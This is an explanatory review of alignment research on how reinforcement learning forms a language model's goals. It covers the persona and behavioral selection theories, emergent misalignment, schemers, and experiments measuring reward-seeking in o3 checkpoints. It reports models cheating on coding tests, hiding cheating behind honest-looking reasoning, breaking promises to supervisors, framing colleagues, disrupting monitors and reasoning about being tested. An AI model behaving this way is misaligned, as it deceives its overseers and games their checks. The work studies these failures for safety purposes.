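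Another approach is to give RL something new to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a teacher to help with a few problems at the limit of the base model's ability, so that some of the model's attempts begin to succeed. RL then raised pass@256 more consistently than without this help. The teacher's help introduced the new reasoning and RL made it more common, so the gain does not show what reward can do alone.

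Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives every token some probability, so a base model could in principle produce any solution. Suppose a proof depends on ten choices and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would find the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If RL raised each probability to 90%, the model would succeed about 35% of the time. RL would only have made existing choices more likely, but in practice the model could now prove something it couldn't before. A model can therefore gain abilities without gaining new features, so we can't tell from a list of newly solved problems whether RL created new concepts.

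### Learning what the terminal returns

Ordinary RL for agents leaves a large part of their experience out of the training signal. When a coding agent types commands into a terminal, it reads the error messages and file contents that come back, but training adjusts only its own commands according to whether the whole task succeeded. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added a loss for predicting the terminal's output:

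$$L = L_{\text{RL}} - \frac{\lambda}{|O|}\sum_{t \in O} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *O* is the set of positions that contain terminal output, |*O*| is the number of such positions, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, and λ, set to 0.05, controls the weight of prediction.

This is close to the comparison missing from the earlier experiments, the one along the bottom row of the two-by-two table. Both versions learn from their own actions, but only one is also trained to predict the results. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version solved, on held-out tasks like those in training and on a harder public test, TerminalBench-2.0.

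| | 8B model: held-out | 8B model: public test | 14B model: held-out | 14B model: public test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.2 | 1.6 | 35.3 | 4.3 |
| Reward only | 54.9 | 2.7 | 60.3 | 5.2 |
| Reward and prediction | 63.7 | 5.2 | 65.0 | 10.8 |

Shrivastava and colleagues then measured how well each model predicted terminal output in sessions that a larger model had produced. Training with reward alone barely changed these predictions, even though it had made the agents much better at their tasks. With the added loss, the 8B model's average error on the held-out tasks fell from 0.29 to 0.07 per token, so the typical probability it gave the actual next token rose from about 75% to 93%. The models could therefore have learned much more about terminals than they apparently learned from reward alone, although their predictions might have improved more on sessions like their own.

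Shrivastava and colleagues also trained the best 8B model for 100 steps on prediction alone. At its best point, this raised success by 10 percentage points on a set of Python tasks and 5.2 on another set, after they filtered out sessions with badly formed commands. It lowered success by 3.9 points on a third set, where the terminal's output was probably less informative about what to do next.

Predicting results helps only if the agent still does things worth predicting. When λ was 0.2, some agents instead collapsed into sessions whose output was easy to predict but useless.

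The ECHO experiments measured predictions and task success, not features, so they don't show whether the added loss created new representations. But on a teleosemantic theory, the added loss should affect what the agent's states are about. If training keeps a state because it helps predict whether a file exists, there is more reason to say the state is about the file than if training keeps it only because it was active before high scores.

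### The same feature in a different role

The reuse of old features makes it more likely that pretraining had already formed *C* and RL put it to use. This would also fit the persona selection model, a theory that later training mostly selects among characters a model learned from human text. But a feature can stay the same while its effect on the model's choices changes.

Du and colleagues found an example in a set of arithmetic features. These features were already strong when the original model solved a problem, so RL had not created them. Removing them from the RL model lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Yet adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered at most 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through RL. The features faded as the original model wrote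 a solution but stayed active in the RL model. RL had therefore changed when the model used them, which comparing the two dictionaries alone would not reveal.

RL could also change the role of a less welcome feature. People write about examiners and answer keys, so pretraining could give a model a feature for what a grader will accept, without that feature affecting its arithmetic. RL could then make the feature influence which answer the model chooses. A crosscoder comparing the models before and after RL might still score the feature at 0.5, meaning that they share it equally, even though RL had changed the goal that guides the model's answers. Reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, could arise this way. Researchers have reported reward-seeking in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model.

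Theories differ on whether such a change of role also changes what the feature refers to. On Neander's account, the feature keeps its content if it still responds to the same things. Millikan's account implies that RL gives the feature a new history of success, which could eventually change its content. On either account, a developer would need to separate correctness from agreement with the key by editing the feature in both models and comparing the effects on their answers to questions where the key is wrong. The feature studies above did not separate the two, because their models were trained mostly on maths with keys that were presumably accurate. Those models also had at most 8 billion weights.

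Comparing features can miss large changes in a model's behavior. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the model's arithmetic features remained stable throughout, but its solutions to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to give only the answer in the required wrapper. Its scores on those problems stayed high, and it still wrote solutions of normal length on new problems.

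## Two accounts of where a trained model's goals come from

Comparing a model's features before and after RL shows which concepts it has, but not which of them it will pursue. Two theories are meant to predict its goals. According to the persona selection model, a trained model's goals are those of a human-like character it learned from text. According to the behavioral selection model, they are whatever goals led to the actions that training reinforced.

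### The Assistant as a character

Predicting how a story continues requires keeping track of what people want. Suppose Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and David secretly wants the job himself. A network can't continue this story well without some representation of both people's aims and beliefs. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining therefore teaches a network to simulate a huge number of characters, or personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's texts.

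Developers then have the network continue dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. Later training changes what the network predicts this character would do. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's traits largely explain how the product behaves, because users mostly deal with the Assistant. The network builds the character, including its values, from fragments of many speakers in its training text. If the Assistant aims at correct answers, it presumably uses the same concept of correctness that the network uses when it writes about teachers and accountants.

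Bayes' rule gives a simple version of what the theory implies about training. For a character *c*, a prompt *x* and an answer *y* that training makes more likely,

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Training on an answer thus makes the Assistant more like the characters who would have given it. Marks and colleagues think the evidence rules out a strict version of this idea, in which training does nothing else, but the idea still explains some otherwise puzzling results.

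### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code that answered users' programming requests but contained security holes the users had not asked for and were not told about. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broader and often worse behaviour.

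Suppose 1 in 100 of the characters the Assistant might be is malicious. Suppose also that malicious characters leave a security hole in 60% of their coding answers and well-meaning ones in 2%. One answer with a security hole raises the odds of malice from 1:99 to 30:99, and a second raises them to 900:99, or about 9 to 1. A malicious character would also give bad medical advice, so such advice becomes more likely too. The same thing can happen with other traits. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 1880s.

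*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. One model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with RL, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, so they suggest that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona.

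To look for such a representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text and searched for features that grew stronger with misalignment. One, which they called the toxic persona feature, controlled the behaviour most strongly. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Marks and colleagues note that this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

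In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is good evidence that the features represent villainy in ordinary text as well as in the Assistant, though it doesn't prove that those stories created them.

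### Asking for the bad behaviour

If a user asks for insecure code, a helpful programmer may supply it as readily as a malicious one. If both do so 90% of the time, the odds of malice stay at 1:99 after the answer, even though the code is the same as before. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising the child for playing a bully in a school play.

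Experiments support the prediction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaving it out after training. This almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The examples taught much the same actions with and without the instruction, so the actions alone can't explain the difference in misalignment.

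The reversal is less complete than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained in this way could still become misaligned when a later prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. They found similar hidden effects after diluting bad data with good. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when it was also instructed to format the answer as a Python string.

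A single malicious character doesn't easily explain a model that misbehaves only when Python is mentioned, because a malicious person's character wouldn't depend on that cue. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas, which appear only when certain cues are present. This keeps the idea of characters but makes the theory less useful for prediction, because a developer who has studied the usual Assistant may not have seen the persona that appears with a different prompt.

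### How much the character explains

Other evidence comes from comparing the Assistant with characters that models aren't trained to play by default. In a study that Anthropic describes, researchers prompted three open-weight models to play 275 characters and recorded the models' activations. The characters differed most along a direction with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other, and the Assistant was near the consultants. Models that had only been pretrained had a very similar direction, already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches.

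The Assistant may have started as one character among many, but later training does seem to give it a special place. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites findings that some models can recognise their own writing after later training, whereas pretrained models cannot, and interprets this as recognition of the Assistant.

Some model behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 once denied that 3 + 5 = 8 immediately after confirming it. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to poor simulation, just as a character in a novel may claim that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know the right figure. The explanation is plausible for each example, but it makes the theory hard to refute because it could account for almost any inhuman behaviour.

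Marks and colleagues ran a coin-toss experiment whose result is harder to explain. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose a task. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant writing a program to plan the poisoning of a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the user's words. The Assistant's traits might be affecting everything the network writes, or the network might have acquired preferences of its own.

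Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the network has goals of its own. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no aims. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Researchers often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, behind a smiling mask. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play.

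One example of the middle view is a model that developers train to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could play Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. It could also play Alice most of the time but, when someone asks about the Olympics, switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case neither character lies, but the system still misleads the user, and studying the characters' honesty would not reveal the problem.

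Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right. They expect that much more reinforcement learning would give networks more chances to develop aims that belong to no character. However, they did not find that the theory became a worse guide during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew considerably.

### Goals that get themselves selected

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, from December 2025, describes an AI model as a collection of patterns of thought, which are computations that influence its actions. RL strengthens the patterns that lead to high-scoring actions. We should therefore expect a trained model to contain patterns that cause their own selection, whether or not they resemble anything in a human character.

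Mallen and Shlegeris represent this with a causal graph. In their example of a coding model, a pattern influences the model's actions, which determine which tests the code passes and how highly a reward model rates it. Those two results determine the reward, and the reward determines how much influence the pattern has once the model is in use. That influence then affects what happens in the world. A pattern's goal might be any point along this chain.

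Some patterns aim at the reward itself or at influence after training. These two aims usually favour the same actions, but they can conflict. For example, if developers credibly offered a high reward for something plainly harmful, a model that aims at reward would accept, but one that aims at influence would refuse because accepting would give the developers a reason to retrain it.

Schemers aim at something further along the chain, such as making as many paperclips as possible over the next century. They need influence to achieve it, so they earn high scores during training to gain that influence. Almost any long-term goal could lead to scheming, which is one reason many researchers consider it the most dangerous possibility.

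A model might instead have a collection of proxies that come earlier in the chain. It could aim to write code that passes tests and explanations that satisfy the reward model, and have other habits that apply only in certain tasks. None of these aims has to involve reward. A model with such proxies could score as well as a schemer in training but might do nothing very coherent in a new situation.

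Faulty tests can put the developer's intended goal at a disadvantage, much as the judges' mistakes did to a truth-tracking state. If 5 of every 100 tests are wrong, a model whose goal is to pass tests will outscore one whose goal is to write working code.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect selection to decide everything, since no real training run is long enough to find the highest-scoring pattern. The result also depends on which patterns pretraining made likely, on which are simple for a network to learn, and on developers' own tests. An offer of reward for harmful behaviour can expose a reward-seeker, but a competent schemer would recognise the test and behave well. Testing could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers. Mallen and Shlegeris's model mostly leaves out how an AI system might revise its goals by reflecting on them, which could eventually matter more than selection.

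### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that RL doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward, even though textbooks often describe it as teaching an agent to maximise reward. In the policy gradient, reward only determines how much each update strengthens the computations that produced an action. For example, a trainer might press a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot's computations concern rubbish and bins, training strengthens those computations, and it can't strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot never has any.

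Selecting for high reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, as the agents that ran to the end of CoinRun levels showed. Turner's argument therefore removes a reason to expect reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking won't happen.

Unlike the robot, a language model has read about rewards, graders and RL before its own RL begins. Turner later accepted that thoughts about reward could therefore occur early enough for training to strengthen them. Reward-seeking now seems more likely to Turner than it did in 2022, but Turner still doesn't expect ordinary RL to produce a model that reliably prefers reward to completing its task. A model that writes the expected test results into its program may only want the tests to pass, so such cheating is weak evidence that it wants reward.

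A toy model gives some idea of when reward-seeking might emerge. Suppose each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the grader, with probability *p*, or doesn't. Attempts that do succeed with probability *s*, and the others succeed with probability *l*, which measures the model's ordinary skill at the task. The average reward is

$$J = ps + (1-p)l$$

Training changes *p* and *l* together. If *z* is the log-odds of *p* and *v* is the log-odds of *l*, their gradients are

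$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(s-l), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = (1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

Reward-seeking grows only while it works better than ordinary skill, and it grows slowly while it is rare. Suppose a model seeks reward in 1% of its attempts, and succeeds in 80% of those attempts and 20% of the others. The gradient for ordinary skill is then about 27 times as large as the gradient for reward-seeking. A model trained on a single task may therefore become good at the task before it has any use for thinking about the grader.

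The balance changes if the model trains on many different tasks. Suppose reasoning about graders carries over completely from one task to another, but ordinary skill doesn't carry over at all. With about 27 tasks, the two would initially grow at the same rate. If reward-seeking began ten times rarer, it would take about 270 tasks. These assumptions favour reward-seeking, because ordinary skills such as arithmetic and careful reading also carry over between tasks. Nobody has yet tested the toy model against a real training run, but it gives researchers quantities they could measure: how often a model thinks about its grader, how much that helps, and how well the habit transfers.

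### Are goals from imitation different in kind?

Steven Byrnes distinguishes more sharply between the two training signals. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he observes that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, since a network that learns to expect a word in a given context also learns to write it there. People don't learn this way. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns where to get it, but will join the queue only if they want some. Byrnes thinks a network that copies human behaviour also acquires the human-like desires behind it, whereas an RL agent can understand people's desires without sharing them.

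Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that the only practical ways for an AI to do impressive things are to imitate skilled people or to search for actions that bring about what it wants. He expects an AI that relies on search to be ruthless by default. For example, training it to value human happiness could lead it to drug people, and punishing it for lying could teach it to avoid getting caught. He thinks today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, but that AI far beyond human level would need to rely on search.

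Byrnes supports the claim about today's models with made-up figures for a difficult proof. A network with random weights might produce the proof with probability 10<sup>−50</sup>. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and RL with a program that checks proofs to 30%. Pretraining then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total increase, or 95%, close to Byrnes's own figure of 99%.

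But this calculation measures where abilities come from, not where goals come from. Pretraining might give a model nearly all of its ability to write proofs, flatter examiners and cheat on tests, while a small amount of RL determines which of these it usually does. Byrnes partly anticipates this objection. He argues that selecting for nice behaviour can't separate lasting niceness from niceness that will end when an opportunity arises, and that selecting for success at any cost favours ruthlessness.

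Emergent misalignment is a problem for a simple version of Byrnes's contrast between imitation and RL. Human text includes villains, and Betley and colleagues made a model behave like one by imitation alone. Wang and colleagues produced similar characters with RL. What training encourages can therefore matter as much as whether the model learns it from examples or from a score. Byrnes could reply that these experiments used far less RL than the systems he worries about.

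Other critics ask why a model that begins with human-like values should lose them as it learns to pursue goals. People also learn from success and failure, and their existing values influence which aims they adopt and what they conclude from the results. Developers could also keep training a model's character alongside its skills. Byrnes doubts the effects would last. Such training works because, in human text, people who promise to be honest usually are, and he expects a network to rely less on that regularity as its weights move further from their pretrained state. Evidence from current models doesn't settle how far the weights can move before this happens.

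### Where the accounts meet

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the two theories are written in the same terms. Imagine a model as a mixture of patterns, where pattern *c* has weight *w<sub>c</sub>*. An RL step with a 0/1 score moves in the direction of imitating the model's own successful outputs. If training went all the way and conditioned the mixture on success, the new weights would be

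$$w'_c = w_c\,\frac{P(R=1 \mid c)}{P(R=1)}$$

This is the same Bayesian formula we used for characters, with "earned the point" in place of a particular answer. The persona selection model is mainly about the starting weights and which behaviours are grouped into a single pattern, while the behavioral selection model is mainly about the success rates.

Which matters more depends on how long training continues. Suppose a pattern whose goal is to pass tests always succeeds, and one whose goal is to write working code succeeds 95% of the time. If the test-passing pattern starts at odds of 1 to 99, it catches up after about 90 rounds of such conditioning. If it starts at odds of one in a million, it needs about 270. So a starting weight roughly 10,000 times smaller only triples the number of rounds. Real models aren't fixed mixtures, but the calculation shows why a character from text might explain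 a model well after light training but badly after heavy training.

The theories still differ about what the patterns are like. If they are characters, bad traits should arrive together, so a model that learns to cheat on tests should also become more willing to lie. If they are narrow habits, a model could learn to cheat on tests without becoming more willing to lie. The persona selection model also predicts that the wording of a training prompt can change a model's goals even when its actions and scores stay the same. Suppose an answer key misprints 17 × 6 as 112. A model that answers 112 because the prompt asks it to reproduce the key, misprints included, has followed an instruction. A model that knowingly answers 112 when the prompt asks for the true product has put its score above the truth. Both answers earn the same point, but only the second suggests a dishonest character.

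Reward-seeking fits either account, because the text that teaches models about graders also describes students who study only what will be on the exam and managers who manipulate their targets. A reward-seeking model could be playing such a person, in which case it might also acquire the person's cynicism or fear of getting caught. It could also have learned a general strategy for scoring well that uses the concept of a grader without that person's other traits. Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader can help detect reward-seeking, but they may not distinguish these two forms.

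### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader, tests both theories. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's own RL coding tasks also became misaligned in unrelated tests. Selection explains the cheating, since it earned points, but doesn't by itself explain the wider misbehaviour, which had earned nothing. The persona selection model does explain it, because a programmer who cheats is more likely than an honest one to do other bad things.

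In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with openly available models. Their coding tasks had three loopholes. One let a program exit with a success signal before the tests ran. Some models learned of the loopholes from a prompt that also prohibited their use. Others learned of them from about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. The table gives rates of misaligned behaviour, in percent, for some of the runs in which models learned to cheat.

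| Model and source of knowledge | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0 | 18 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1 | 4 | 18 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4 | 27 | 7 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

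Misbehaviour spread, but unevenly. In the worst run, the test about framing a colleague accounts for 65 of the 77 percentage points that make up the average. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models on the same tasks without the loopholes. The document-trained Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model, but the evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker because its comparison model had also become slightly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that exploited graders on real coding tasks, though it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

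A wholly malicious character should have done badly on more of the tests. These results seem to fit better with a character that has particular faults, or a set of habits that transfer to only some situations. The models' size and training may also matter, since Golechha and colleagues could not use Anthropic's models or tasks.

Two further findings suggest that text contributes to the spread of misalignment. Training on the synthetic documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any RL, so reward can't have caused that part of the change. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this in their model. In some RL runs, Golechha and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. Olmo 32B then tended to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, and it was less misaligned elsewhere than when it reasoned openly about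 cheating. Golechha and colleagues suggest it may have memorised the trick. If so, cheating that a model represents as cheating may cause more misalignment elsewhere than cheating that has become a habit, even when both earn the same reward.

Developers already use the persona account. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has told models during production RL that reward hacking is acceptable, so that hacking no longer implies a bad character. They tested similar instructions with supervised fine-tuning, not RL. Training on the model's own outputs reduced the misalignment that later prompts could trigger but did not eliminate it.

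## Testing whether a model aims at the task or at its grader

A model may do honest work because it aims at the task or because it aims at the grader's verdict. In training, the two aims usually lead to the same actions. In CoinRun, researchers could separate two possible goals by moving the coin, but that kind of fix is less useful against a model that aims at the verdict. Suppose a developer finds the misprinted answer to 17 × 6, corrects the key and continues training. A model that aims at correct answers gives 102, and so does a model that aims at the verdict and expects the grader to accept 102. Even if the developer corrected every key in the training set, a model that predicts its grader well would still earn full marks.

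The two models would behave differently if their beliefs about the grader changed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, built a test on this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and their definition of "grader" also covers whatever evaluates or monitors a finished model.

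### Planting opposite beliefs

The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to state in the prompt what the grader rewards, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as invented style guides and news articles, that presented a claim about what a grader rewards as true. The documents never described how an AI model responds, so they gave the model no behaviour to copy.

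Planting one belief was not enough to show what a model was aiming at. In an early experiment, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then had it read documents about an invented EU law requiring list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that wants to please users might infer that users like whatever graders reward.

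The researchers therefore set the grader against a second party. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers style *f* and the other party prefers its opposite, ¬*f*. A second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses style *f* in a share *p* of its answers and the second copy in a share *q*, the measure is the difference between their log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$ A positive gap means that the copies side with the grader. Both copies read about the same parties and the same styles, so the effect of merely mentioning comprehensions should cancel out.

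The style choices were comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. None has a right answer, so a model has little reason to switch except to please someone. The other parties were users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens.

### Four checkpoints of o3

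Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from an RL run in the training of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and none of these checkpoints had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used.

For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies and compared the style of their code on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between pairs of other parties changed much less, so the checkpoints had not simply become more likely to follow anyone the documents described. But in tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the grader's lead over users more likely shrank than grew. The gap between users and EU law, one of the controls, probably grew a little.

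A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model needed an editing tool to finish a coding task, but it could get the necessary access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

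| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The planted belief changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar difference between the checkpoints.

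The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion had not made it less honest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty had made it much more honest, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Honesty that depends on such a belief gives a developer little assurance, because it could disappear once the model comes to believe that nobody is grading honesty.

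### Does the gap measure what it should?

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right target for each version. For example, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them than when users did. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the training had shifted it towards users on every evaluation. The test therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which party it most aims to please.

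Better evidence comes from two models that the group did not train. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, with RL on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected Kimi less. Although the planted documents never mentioned test files, learning to cheat had apparently made the models more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences in code.

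Højmark and colleagues also looked for other explanations of the trend in o3. The trend remained when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning, when they used raw percentages instead of log-odds, and when they counted only answers in which the model had correctly recalled a planted preference, although few answers from the early checkpoint passed this last filter. They have not yet tested whether "grader" is more closely associated with coding than "user" or "leadership" is. They could do this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide.

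When the o3 checkpoints mentioned a planted preference in their reasoning, it was almost always the grader's. The tests are supposed to present a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's, but a model that remembers only that graders like double quotes may not notice the conflict. It might use double quotes because it thinks they are good practice. The models could usually name the user's preference when asked, and those trained to please a party recalled that party's preferences best, so selective memory may itself be a sign of whom a model tries to please. But a model can think about graders more often without putting them above users, and the style tests don't separate the two well.

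The version of the test that stated the preferences in the prompt also gave a different result, showing reward-seeking in both the early and late checkpoints but no consistent increase between them. Across five other prompt-based tests, each checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth. With a newer model, GPT-5.5, a one-line label at the start of the user's message turned a clear lean towards the grader into a slight lean away from it.

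The researchers think the late checkpoint's reasoning about being tested distorted these results, and they note that the checkpoint had also become worse at following instructions overall. This is plausible, but they had expected reward-seeking to rise, and they judge the prompt-based method partly by its failure to show that rise. The Redwood models are a better reason to trust the planted beliefs, because the researchers knew independently how those models had been trained.

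They acknowledge other limits. The trend comes from one RL run, and most of the tasks were short. They had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If a new model showed no gap, it would therefore be hard to know whether the model or the recipe was responsible. Fine-tuning may also change more than the intended belief. A follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would remove its knowledge if it scored too well on a test. Sometimes the model concluded that the developers had already done so, and did badly because it thought it was no longer clever enough.

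A reader asked in a published comment whether the method works only because developers don't yet use it in training, so models have had no reason to become suspicious. One of the researchers replied that false documents might stop working on more capable models. Suspicion seems rare for now, since the group searched about 80,000 answers and found one that included speculation that the planted information was fake.

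A small gap would not show that a model aims at the task, either, because the test misses proxies that don't involve a grader. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal, but it would have shown no gap because it had no beliefs about graders to change. A coding model with a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests could also show a small gap.

### Reasoning from outside the story

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied the late checkpoint's habit of thinking about tests by examining reasoning from the same RL run. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario it has been given. For instance, a model assigned to keep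 an airline's safety logs might reason about how a program will score its reply.

Metagaming became more common during the training run, in tests of both alignment and capabilities. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment training. In one scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

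Metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model can reason about a grader and then ignore it, and a reward-seeker that takes its prompt at face value may never reason beyond the scenario it describes. Metagaming also had no simple link to the model's behaviour. In many alignment tests, the rate of bad actions stayed high or rose as metagaming increased. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of the "bad boy" character from the work on emergent misalignment, and successful reward hacking was very rare during this part of the run. Metagaming can therefore increase without much rewarded cheating or an obviously malicious persona.

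Early in the run, the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare in the model's reasoning. Later they became more common and more often referred to whatever was judging the model from outside the scenario. This resembles the change in "Madagascar", which came to name something new without anyone intending it, and it may be a counterexample to the idea that a model's words keep their public reference through RL. The evidence is limited because it depends on how researchers interpreted rather tangled reasoning. "Scoreboard" is also a natural metaphor for being judged, though "aggregator" is harder to explain that way.

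Safety training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the finished o3, metagaming fell from 55% to 3% of answers in a scenario about falsifying logs, but only from 62% to 58% in an impossible coding task. It rose from 24% to 55% in a test where the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not know whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight in the log scenario or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

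A model's activations sometimes reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that steering Claude Fable 5 against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The changes in behaviour were mostly in style and presentation, according to Anthropic's system card.

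### A field called reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test of the same o3 run. A model has to output a number, and a field in the prompt hints that an odd number will earn reward, contrary to the instructions. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the finished o3.

The model increasingly followed the hint when the field was called something like "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". If the model had been following any conspicuous hint, the name should have made no difference. One interpretation is that it had a concept of reward that covered several words and excluded quantities that a system is supposed to keep low.

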